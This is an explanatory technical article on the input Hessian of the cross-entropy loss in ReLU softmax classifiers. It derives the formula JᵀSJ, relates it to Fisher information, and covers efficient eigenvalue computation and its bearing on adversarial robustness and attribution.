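# Input Hessians of softmax classifiers in ReLU networks and what curvature reveals about robustness

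## What are a ReLU network, a softmax classifier and an input Hessian?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Its input Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how the classifier's output, or its error, curves as the input changes. This curvature is relevant to how small a change to an input can alter the predicted class, and to how well an explanation of one prediction applies to nearby inputs. Researchers have also used it to find unusual training examples.

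The input Hessian has a short exact formula in ReLU networks with a softmax output, a common type of classifier. Before the softmax, such a network is linear on each of many small pieces of the input space, so all the curvature within a piece comes from the softmax.

### From logits to a prediction

Let x be the input, a vector of length d, and let c be the number of classes. The last layer of the network produces c raw scores, the logits z, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

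p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_c))

Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The usual measure of a classifier's error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

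The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit, here 2 − 1 = 1. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs where the margin is zero, so that two classes tie for the highest logit. Margin and probability carry different information. Doubling all three logits raises the margin to 2 and the probability of "cat" to 0.87, but doesn't change the predicted class for any input.

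### How a ReLU network splits into linear regions

A unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit is either on or off.

A network with one input x, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, shows the consequence. The hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the logits are z_A = 2h₁ − 3h₂ and z_B = 1 + h₂. The first unit switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1, so there are three cases.

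| Inputs | Units that are on | z_A | z_B | Slopes of z_A and z_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | the first | 2x | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| x > 1 | both | 3 − x | x | −1 and 1 |

In each row, both logits are straight lines. The three intervals are the network's linear regions, and the slopes can jump at the borders between them, x = 0 and x = 1. Class A has the higher logit between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, so the decision boundary consists of those two points, each in the interior of a region.

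The same thing happens in a network of any size. Once it is settled which units are on, each ReLU layer amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For two hidden layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an output layer W₃, the logits become

z = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + constant

and the product of the five matrices is a single c-by-d matrix. Strictly speaking this map is affine, because of the constant, but "linear" is the usual word. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, point out that one ordinary pass of the input through the network reveals which units are on, so the matrix costs little more to obtain than the prediction. Each hidden unit also contributes one linear inequality that the inputs of the region must satisfy. A region is therefore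 a convex body with flat sides, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon.

A ReLU network can have a very large number of regions. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a one-input network with four ReLUs per layer whose output zigzags. Each added layer repeats the zigzag inside every existing piece, so L layers give 4^L regions, or 1,024 for five layers. The count also depends on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six conflicting definitions in the literature and gives a six-unit network that has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. The definitions disagree partly because neighbouring regions can have different units switched on but share the same linear function. The survey defines a region as the set of inputs that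 switch the same units on, which is the natural definition for work with derivatives because the on/off pattern determines the slopes.

The outermost regions extend to infinity, so the gap between logits can grow without limit and push a softmax probability towards 1. In the small network above, z_B exceeds z_A by 2x − 3 when x is large, so at x = 10 the margin is 17 and the probability of class B is within one part in ten million of 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input drives one softmax probability towards 1, however little the result resembles the training data, provided that no two logits have identical slopes within a region. The leftmost region of the example violates that condition because both slopes are zero there, so the probability of class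 B stays at 0.73 however far left x moves.

### Which layers keep the property and which break it

Hein and colleagues list common additions to weighted sums and ReLUs that leave a practical network piecewise linear. A convolution, which slides one small set of weights across an image, is a weighted sum with many repeated weights. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, and a sum of linear functions is linear. Average pooling is linear for the same reason. Max pooling outputs the largest of several numbers, so it is linear as long as the same number stays the largest, and it creates additional borders where the largest number changes.

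A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each unit's value, divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time the mean and standard deviation are stored constants, so the layer applies a fixed scale and shift, and the network remains piecewise linear, as Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *AffineLens*. During training both numbers come from the current batch, so the network's response to one example depends on the other examples in the batch, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*. The second derivatives for a single input therefore have definite values only for a given batch.

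Three components of modern networks break the property. The first is the GELU, an activation function that multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), which introduced the function, describes it as having curvature "at all points". The derivatives in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) show that this is true except at t = ±√2, where the second derivative is zero. The second derivative peaks at 0.80 when t = 0.

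Softmax attention, the core of the transformer architecture, combines the elements of a sequence using weights computed from the sequence with a softmax. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the slopes of the standard version can grow without limit. Standard attention therefore cannot consist of finitely many linear pieces, because it would then have only finitely many slopes.

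Layer normalisation resembles batch normalisation, except that it computes the mean and standard deviation from the values of a single example, at test time as well as in training. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that the operation is nonlinear. In their geometric description, dividing by the standard deviation places every output on a sphere, which contains no flat piece larger than a point. With only two units the sphere is a pair of points, so the argument needs three or more. Interpretability researchers sometimes avoid the nonlinearity by treating the standard deviation at a given input as a constant, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does to divide a transformer's output among its components. This keeps the output at that input unchanged but discards part of the derivative.

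Convolutional image classifiers with ReLUs and test-time batch normalisation have exact linear regions, but most transformers do not. The original transformer used ReLUs in some of its layers. *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI* (2024) lists GPT-2 and the vision transformer ViT among the models that replaced them with GELUs, and attention would prevent exact linear regions even with ReLUs. Transformers also have input Hessians, but their curvature arises throughout the network as well as in the final softmax.

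### Slope, change of slope and direction of bending

The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes, one for each input feature. Stacking the gradients of a classifier's c logits gives the logit Jacobian J, a matrix with c rows and d columns. Row k, written w_k, is the gradient of logit k. In the small network, J has two rows and one column, and the last column of the table above gives its entries for each region.

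The input Hessian H is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of the loss along feature i changes as feature j increases. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) defines it this way for the cross-entropy loss, and "input Hessian" has that meaning here unless otherwise specified. When the input is a single number, H is the second derivative of the loss. In the small network, with A as the true class, the slope of the loss rises from −0.90 at x = 0.6 to −0.71 at x = 0.8. This is an average rate of 0.95, close to the second derivative at the midpoint, which is about 0.96. The logits are straight lines between these points, so their second derivatives are zero and the curvature of the loss comes entirely from the softmax and the logarithm.

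With several features, how much the loss bends depends on the direction in which the input moves. The second derivative of the loss along a direction v of length one is vᵀHv. A small step along an eigenvector of H changes the gradient only along that eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is the change per unit of distance. A d-by-d Hessian has d eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to each other. For example, a two-feature Hessian whose four entries are all 1 has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1), which raises both features together, and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1), which raises one and lowers the other.

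A Hessian H is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently if vᵀHv is zero or more for every direction v. The example qualifies, since vᵀHv = (v₁ + v₂)². When the Hessian at a point is positive semidefinite, the loss there either curves upwards or has zero curvature in each direction. A Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and −1 is not positive semidefinite and describes a saddle. An eigenvalue of zero means only that the loss doesn't curve in the corresponding direction, and it may still climb steeply in a straight line.

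### Robustness, adversarial examples and attribution

Croce and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at an input as the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Size is measured with a norm, most commonly the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one feature. In the small network, the input x = 0.7 has a robustness of 0.2, its distance to the decision boundary at 0.5.

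An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets it wrong. In images, the alteration can be almost invisible to a person. Adversarial training defends against these examples by training the network on inputs altered, within a permitted distance, to raise the loss.

An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Inside a linear region, a simple candidate for this score is the feature's value times its slope in w_k. These products add up to logit k minus its constant term.

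### The input Hessian and the weight Hessian

Most writing on curvature in neural networks concerns the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights, normally averaged over the training set. A trained network and its data have one weight Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight, often millions. The input Hessian keeps the weights fixed, has a row and a column for every input feature, and is computed separately for each input. *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) is one of the works that use both.

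Research on "flat minima" is about the weight Hessian. A minimum is a setting of the weights where small changes don't lower the training loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. *Flatness After All?* (2025) describes the recurring claim that networks at flat minima do better on new data, but also mentions a result that networks can do well at minima of any sharpness.

Rescaling a network's weights can change the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights without changing the input Hessian. If we multiply the weight into the small network's first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weight from that unit to z_A by 10, the logits and the input Hessian stay the same at every x. But the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight becomes 100 times larger wherever the unit is on. Other measures of flatness have related weaknesses. *Do Flatter Minima Drive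 Better Generalization?* (2026) notes that relative flatness can change substantially with the network's confidence even when the final classifier is unchanged.

The input Hessian and the weight Hessian are partly related. A small change δ to the input shifts the sums in the first layer by W₁δ, and a suitable change to W₁ would produce the same shift for that input. But the change to W₁ would also affect every other input, and changes to the weights of later layers have no equivalent change to the input. Some evidence connects the weight Hessian with robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which flatter minima were correlated with better robustness on new data. This correlation across trained networks doesn't show how strongly the loss curves around any particular input. Work on curvature around inputs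 is much scarcer than work on the weight Hessian, as Garg and colleagues observed in 2023, and until then it had dealt mainly with adversarial robustness.

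## How is the input Hessian calculated, and is it constant within a linear region?

Inside a linear region, the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is H = JᵀSJ, where J is the logit Jacobian and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the softmax probabilities p. J is constant within the region, but p changes with the input, so the Hessian is not constant.

### Derivation from the chain rule

The input affects the loss only through the logits. The derivation therefore starts with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, then applies the chain rule to reach the input. Let y be the label vector, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The loss is −Σ_k y_k log p_k, and inserting the definition of the softmax turns this into

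L = log(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_c)) − z_true

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is p_k, and the last term subtracts 1 if k is the true class. The slope of the loss with respect to logit k is therefore p_k − y_k. Since y is fixed, the second derivatives of the loss are the first derivatives of the probabilities. When z_k increases, p_k rises at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and each other probability p_j falls at the rate p_j p_k. These rates, with a minus sign for the falls, are the entries of S. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, S is

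| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| dog | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| fox | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Each row sums to zero because raising all the logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the sum of the logit gradients w_k, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that logit:

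g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k = Jᵀ(p − y)

Both p_k and w_k can depend on the input, so differentiating once more gives two terms:

H = JᵀSJ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) Hess(z_k)

The first term comes from the change in the probabilities, and the second comes from the change in the logit gradients. Hess(z_k) is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of logit k. Inside a linear region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so Hess(z_k) is zero and only JᵀSJ remains.

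We can check this formula on the one-input network from the previous section. At x = 0.7, its logits have slopes 2 and 0 and its two probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, so JᵀSJ is about 2² × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.96. This agrees with the earlier estimate from the change in slope between x = 0.6 and x = 0.8.

This result comes from two papers. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) proved that the input Hessian of a ReLU network with convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without batch normalisation, is positive semidefinite at almost every input and has rank at most c. They wrote out both terms of the chain rule and dropped the second. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) stated the explicit formula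 H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ as Proposition 1, where W is the transpose of J.

Yao and colleagues reduced the Hessian to a product of three matrices and listed the entries of the middle one in a lemma. Singla and colleagues later put these pieces into one formula and used it to obtain the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. They believed that they were the first to derive the exact Hessian for piecewise linear networks and noted that Yao and colleagues had proved only the bound on the rank, which understates the earlier work. Both results leave out the borders between regions, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

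### The Hessian as a covariance

Suppose we pick a class at random according to the softmax probabilities and look at the gradient of its logit. The average gradient is m = Σ_k p_k w_k, and the covariance matrix of the gradients around this average is exactly the first term of the Hessian:

JᵀSJ = Σ_k p_k (w_k − m)(w_k − m)ᵀ

*Model Merging* (2026) also describes S as the covariance of a categorical variable, which here is the randomly picked class. Multiplying S by J on both sides gives the covariance of the logit gradients.

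Along a direction v of length one, the curvature of the loss is then the variance of the logits' slopes. If s_k is the slope of logit k along v,

vᵀHv = Σ_k p_k s_k² − (Σ_k p_k s_k)²

Suppose the three logits in the cat, dog and fox example have slopes 2, 0 and −1 along some direction. Weighted by the class probabilities, the average slope is 1.24 and the average squared slope is 2.75, so the curvature is 2.75 − 1.24² = 1.21. Slopes of 7, 5 and 4 would give the same curvature because adding 5 to every slope doesn't change the variance. The loss curves strongly along a direction only if the network divides its probability among classes whose logits change at different rates.

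H is positive semidefinite because a variance can't be negative. Both papers prove this from the entries of S instead. In each row of S, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. S is also symmetric, so by Gershgorin's circle theorem, which locates eigenvalues from the sizes of a matrix's entries, it has no negative eigenvalues. As Yao and colleagues point out, the loss can still be non-convex in the input, because its slope can jump downwards at a border between linear regions.

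The rank of H is at most c − 1, one less than the bound of Yao and colleagues, because each row of S sums to zero and S therefore sends the vector (1, ..., 1) to zero. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images, has ten classes and 3,072 input features, so at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues of H can be non-zero. For the inputs that Singla and colleagues used from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the limit is 999 out of 150,528.

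The directions with eigenvalue zero are those in which all the logits change at the same rate. Moving the input along one of them leaves the probabilities unchanged as long as the input stays in its linear region. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, which matters for attacks that choose a direction by multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian. Yao and colleagues found that such attacks on CIFAR-10 were mostly weaker than attacks based on the gradient alone, and suggested the Hessian's low rank, and the numerical problems it causes, as one reason.

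The true label doesn't appear in JᵀSJ. If we change the label from "cat" to "fox", the loss changes by z_cat − z_fox, which is linear within the region and adds no curvature. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by a different calculation. The logarithms of all c probabilities have the same Hessian with respect to the logits, −S. The loss sums these logarithms with weights −y_k, and the entries of y sum to one, so its Hessian with respect to the logits is S for any label. This also holds for soft labels, which divide the label among several classes.

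H can therefore be computed for unlabeled inputs, but the gradient depends on the true class. At x = 0.7 in the small network, the loss has slope −0.80 if the true class is A and 1.20 if it is B, but its second derivative is 0.96 in both cases.

### The link to Fisher information

The input Fisher information measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the input. Its definition uses the gradient of log p_k, which is w_k − m. We multiply this gradient by its own transpose and average over the classes with weights p_k:

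F = Σ_k p_k (w_k − m)(w_k − m)ᵀ

This is the covariance matrix above, so inside a linear region the Hessian of the loss and the Fisher information are the same matrix.

Because H equals F, it also describes how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in the input, without reference to the loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the input moves by a small step δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½δᵀFδ. In the small network, a step from x = 0.7 to x = 0.8 gives ½ × 0.96 × 0.1² = 0.0048, while the exact divergence is 0.0047. The predicted probabilities therefore respond strongly to a small step along an eigenvector of H with a large eigenvalue.

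### The Hessian of one class probability

Some methods differentiate the probability of a class instead of the loss. Its gradient is p_k(w_k − m), so the probability of class k rises along directions in which its logit grows faster than the average. The second derivative has two sources. A change in the factor p_k contributes p_k(w_k − m)(w_k − m)ᵀ. A change in the average gradient m contributes −p_k JᵀSJ, since the derivative of m with respect to the input is JᵀSJ. Together they give

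Hess(p_k) = p_k[(w_k − m)(w_k − m)ᵀ − JᵀSJ]

This matrix can have eigenvalues of either sign. Along a given direction, a class's probability curves upwards if the squared difference between its logit's slope and the probability-weighted average slope exceeds the variance of the slopes, and downwards if it is smaller. With slopes of 2, 0 and −1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", the variance is 1.21 and the squared differences are 0.58, 1.54 and 5.02. Subtracting the variance from each squared difference and multiplying by the class's probability gives second derivatives of −0.42 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.34 for "fox". These add up to zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

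With three or more classes, a single probability can curve upwards along one direction and downwards along another, so its Hessian can have both positive and negative eigenvalues. The Hessian has at most one positive eigenvalue because it is a rank-one matrix minus a positive semidefinite one.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, use second derivatives of this kind in a method for detecting inputs that differ from the training data in ways that affect the classifier. For most of their image experiments they differentiate the probability of the predicted class. They note that in a piecewise linear network with a softmax output, the sum of the eigenvalues, which their method uses, requires only the first derivatives of the logits:

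trace Hess(p_k) = p_k(‖w_k − m‖² − Σ_j p_j ‖w_j − m‖²)

If a ReLU network has no smooth output function such as softmax, as when it predicts a number, its second derivatives with respect to the input are zero almost everywhere.

The input Hessian of a classifier's logits is also zero inside a linear region, so it matters whether a paper differentiates the logits or the loss. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states that the second-order derivative of a ReLU network is zero, then presents the formula of Singla and colleagues as an approximation to the input Hessian of the loss. Inside a region, the first statement is correct for the logits but wrong for the loss, and the formula for the loss's Hessian is exact.

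The zero Hessian of the logits is an obstacle for the attacks Wang and colleagues describe, which alter an input to change its attribution but not the predicted class. If the attribution is the gradient of a logit, it is constant within a linear region, so its derivative is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. A common solution is to replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while computing the attack.

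### What is constant within a linear region

A two-class example shows how much the Hessian of the loss can vary while J stays fixed. With two classes, the formula depends on J only through the difference between the two logit gradients, a = w_1 − w_2. Let M be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2, and let p be the probability of class 1, which is 1/(1 + exp(−M)). Then

H = p(1 − p) aaᵀ

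Suppose a network has two input features, and a = (3, 4) in one of its linear regions. The matrix aaᵀ has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 25, which is the squared length of a. Since H = p(1 − p)aaᵀ, its only non-zero eigenvalue is 25p(1 − p), with eigenvector (0.6, 0.8), which points along a. The Hessian of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)aaᵀ and has the same eigenvector.

| M | p | Eigenvalue for the loss | Eigenvalue for the probability p |
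|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.62 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.44 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0011 | −0.0011 |

A step of length 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8) raises M by 2, so an input on the decision boundary reaches M = 10 after moving 2 units in that direction. If it stays in the same linear region, the curvature of the loss falls by a factor of about 5,500 over that distance, although the logits' slopes don't change. A step along (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to a, changes neither p nor H.

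The small one-input network shows the same effect. The points x = 1.5 and x = 10 lie in the same linear region, where the slopes of the two logits differ by 2. The second derivative of the loss is 1 at x = 1.5, where the two classes are equally likely, and about 0.0000002 at x = 10.

The rank of H and the directions in which it is zero stay the same across a linear region. They depend only on J, because the softmax never outputs an exact zero and S therefore always has rank c − 1. The non-zero eigenvalues vary with p. With three or more classes, the corresponding eigenvectors can also rotate, because changing the probabilities alters the relative weights of the differences between logit gradients.

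| Quantity | Its Hessian inside a linear region | How it can curve | Constant within the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z_k | 0 | not at all | yes |
| Probability p_k | p_k[(w_k − m)(w_k − m)ᵀ − JᵀSJ] | upwards or downwards | no |
| Log-probability log p_k | −JᵀSJ | never upwards | no |
| Cross-entropy loss | JᵀSJ | never downwards | no |
| Squared loss on the logits | 2JᵀJ | never downwards | yes |

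The squared loss in the last row is the sum of the squared differences between the logits and fixed target values. Its second derivative with respect to the logits is twice the identity matrix, so the input Hessian doesn't depend on the probabilities and is constant within each linear region. Yao and colleagues give a simple example, the loss ‖θx − y‖², whose input Hessian depends on the weights θ but not on x. The input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss would be constant within each region only if p were fixed.

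Treating H as constant can cause errors even when no unit switches. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for attacks that repeatedly move the input along the loss gradient. The derivation assumes that the attack barely changes which units are on, so that the logits remain linear, and uses the Hessian at the starting point for every step. For very small steps, the formula multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by exp(βλ), where β is the step size times the number of steps. J stays constant while the units are fixed, but the attack changes p, and the derivation drops the terms that would account for this.

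The two-class example shows the size of the error. Suppose class 1 is the true class and the attack starts at M = 2, where the gradient has length 0.60 and the eigenvalue is 2.62. If the input stays in its linear region, M reaches zero at β = 0.34. The gradient then has length 2.5, but the formula gives 1.4. At β = 1 the formula gives 8.2, although the true length cannot exceed 5, the length of a.

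Cheng and colleagues report that their formula fitted the measured perturbations well on sixteen ReLU networks. They also found that the gradient grew roughly exponentially during attacks on three networks trained on handwritten digits. Such growth is plausible up to the decision boundary, and the gradient in the example also increases up to that point. Within a linear region, the growth can't continue far beyond the boundary, because the loss there approaches a straight line.

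### Smooth activations, attention and the dropped term

In a network with GELUs, layer normalisation or attention, the logits are curved functions of the input, so the term Σ_k (p_k − y_k) Hess(z_k) is generally not zero. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues and depend on the true label. Its rank can also exceed c − 1, because the logit Hessians may have any rank up to d.

Replacing both ReLUs in the small network with GELUs produces the first two effects. At x = −0.5, which was in the flat leftmost region with ReLUs, the logit of A minus the logit of B now has slope 0.77 and second derivative 1.36, and the probability of A is 0.29. The first term, JᵀSJ, is 0.12 for either label. The second term is −0.97 if A is the true class and 0.39 if B is. The second derivative of the loss is therefore −0.85 for label A and 0.51 for label B, whereas with ReLUs it is zero for both.

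A high probability for the true class doesn't justify ignoring the second term. The factors p_k − y_k do become small as this probability approaches 1, but so does S. For two classes, with p now the probability of the true class, M its logit minus the other logit and a the gradient of M, the full Hessian is

H = (1 − p)[p aaᵀ − Hess(M)]

Both parts contain the factor 1 − p, so it cancels in their ratio. Once p is close to 1, this ratio depends on how the squared slope of M compares with its curvature, and raising p further barely changes the ratio.

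In a transformer, every attention layer can add to the curvature of the logits, so JᵀSJ alone is generally not the Hessian of the loss. It is still the input Fisher information, because that derivation used only first derivatives. It also remains positive semidefinite, independent of the label and of rank at most c − 1. Optimisation researchers call it the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. It measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the input, but the loss can have negative curvature that it does not capture.

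The second term also matters for the weight Hessian, even in ReLU networks. *Model Merging* drops it on the grounds that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. But a network with several layers is piecewise linear in its input, not in all its weights together, because the logits contain products of weights from different layers. In the small network, when the first hidden unit is on, one part of z_A is the product of the input x, the weight into that unit and the weight out of it. The mixed second derivative of z_A with respect to those two weights is then x, which is nonzero unless the input is zero. Dropping the second term is valid when only one layer's weights vary.

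## How is the Hessian of a large network obtained, and what do its eigenvalues look like?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 input features. The input Hessian has about 23 billion entries, which would fill 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. The formula H = JᵀSJ lets us find the eigenvalues without building this matrix. With 1,000 classes, J has about 150 million entries and S has one million.

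### Replacing the large matrix with a small one

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get the probabilities p, then run one backward pass for each logit. A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number with respect to every input feature, so c passes give the c rows of J.
2. Form the c-by-c matrix L = diag(√p) − p(√p)ᵀ, where √p is the vector of square roots of the probabilities. This matrix is a factor of S, because LLᵀ = diag(p) − 2ppᵀ + ppᵀ = S.
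3. Compute the c-by-c matrix C = LᵀJJᵀL and find its eigenvalues. The non-zero ones are exactly the non-zero eigenvalues of H.
4. To get an eigenvector of H, multiply the corresponding eigenvector of C by JᵀL and rescale the result to length one.

Step 3 works because H = BBᵀ and C = BᵀB, where B = JᵀL. If BᵀBu = λu, then multiplying both sides by B gives BBᵀ(Bu) = λ(Bu), so Bu is an eigenvector of H with the same eigenvalue. Column k of B is √p_k(w_k − m), where m is the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities. Entry (i, j) of C is therefore the dot product of the centred gradients w_i − m and w_j − m, multiplied by √(p_i p_j). *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) also starts from the centred gradients when it estimates the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information.

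In the earlier two-class example, the logit gradients differ by a = (3, 4). On the decision boundary, C has 3.125 on its diagonal and −3.125 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 6.25 and 0, as before. C would still be 2-by-2 if the input had 150,528 features.

Singla and colleagues introduced this reduction for the input Hessian, but used the triangular Cholesky factor of S instead of L. The explicit L is slightly more practical because standard Cholesky routines require a matrix without zero eigenvalues, and S always has one. The whole decomposition took about 4.2 seconds per image for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, a million images would take about seven weeks. For an experiment on 1,000 images, they switched to an iterative method because the software of the time couldn't decompose many matrices quickly in parallel.

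Wang and colleagues used the same small matrix during training to penalise the largest eigenvalue of H because, to first order, a step of length δ changes the gradient by at most δ times this eigenvalue.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

If only the largest eigenvalue matters, even J is more than the calculation needs. A Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v. Singla and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Barak Pearlmutter that computing it takes about as long as computing the gradient. In a ReLU network the product has three parts:

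- Jv contains the slope s_k of every logit along v, and one forward pass that carries derivatives along with values gives all of them.
- Multiplying by S turns each slope into p_k(s_k − s̄), where s̄ is the probability-weighted average slope.
- A single backward pass, with these numbers as weights on the logits, multiplies by Jᵀ and gives Hv.

General-purpose software can instead differentiate the gradient a second time. The two methods agree inside a linear region, but in a network with GELUs or attention, the three-part product leaves out the curvature of the logits.

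Power iteration uses these products to estimate the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the components along the other eigenvectors, relative to the leading one, by at most the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink them at least a thousandfold, but if it is 0.9, they keep up to about a third of their relative size.

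The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but keeps all the vectors it generates and combines them to estimate eigenvectors. It converges faster and finds several eigenvalues at once. For a ten-class ReLU network, whose input Hessian has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, it would find every distinct eigenvalue within ten products if the arithmetic were exact. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) used the algorithm on a 110-layer residual network to check whether the leading eigenvectors reveal a mark that an attacker planted in the training images.

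Yao and colleagues ran power iteration separately for each CIFAR-10 image and found much larger top eigenvalues on test images than on training images. For a small convolutional network trained with a batch size of 16, they report a largest eigenvalue of 2.69 on the training images and 200.7 on the test images. Training the same architecture with seven other batch sizes gave values between 1.41 and 5.18 on training images and between 100 and 240 on test images.

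The softmax probabilities could account for most of this gap. Yao and colleagues trained the networks until they classified every training image correctly and the average loss was 0.001 or lower. A loss of 0.001 means a probability of 0.999 for the true class. With two classes, p(1 − p) is then about 0.001, or 1/250 of its maximum of 0.25. The observed ratio of 75 could therefore arise even if the logits are no steeper around test images.

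### The trace, the norm and the largest eigenvalue

Two summaries of the spectrum have closed forms. The trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is the probability-weighted spread of the logit gradients around their mean:

trace H = Σ_k p_k ‖w_k − m‖²

Dividing the trace by d gives the average curvature over all directions. The squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, depends on the angles between the gradients as well:

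‖H‖² = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j [(w_i − m)·(w_j − m)]²

Both take c backward passes. With many classes, a random estimate of the trace can take less computation. If the entries of a random vector v are +1 or −1 with equal probability, vᵀHv equals the trace on average, because the products of different entries average to zero. Each draw needs only the slopes of the logits along v, since vᵀHv is their variance.

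These estimates are least precise for a Hessian with one dominant eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue's eigenvector is spread over many features, the standard deviation of a single draw is about 1.4 times the trace, and reducing the typical error to 10% of the trace takes about 200 draws. For a ten-class network, ten backward passes give the exact trace. The random estimate is therefore more useful with a thousand classes, or for the full Hessian of a network that isn't piecewise linear.

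Since H has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is at least as large as its largest eigenvalue. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) relies on this when it adds the trace of the input Fisher information to the training loss. The trace can be up to c − 1 times the largest eigenvalue, which happens when H has c − 1 equal non-zero eigenvalues.

A different upper bound needs only the logit gradients:

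largest eigenvalue of H ≤ max over i, j of ‖w_i − w_j‖² / 4

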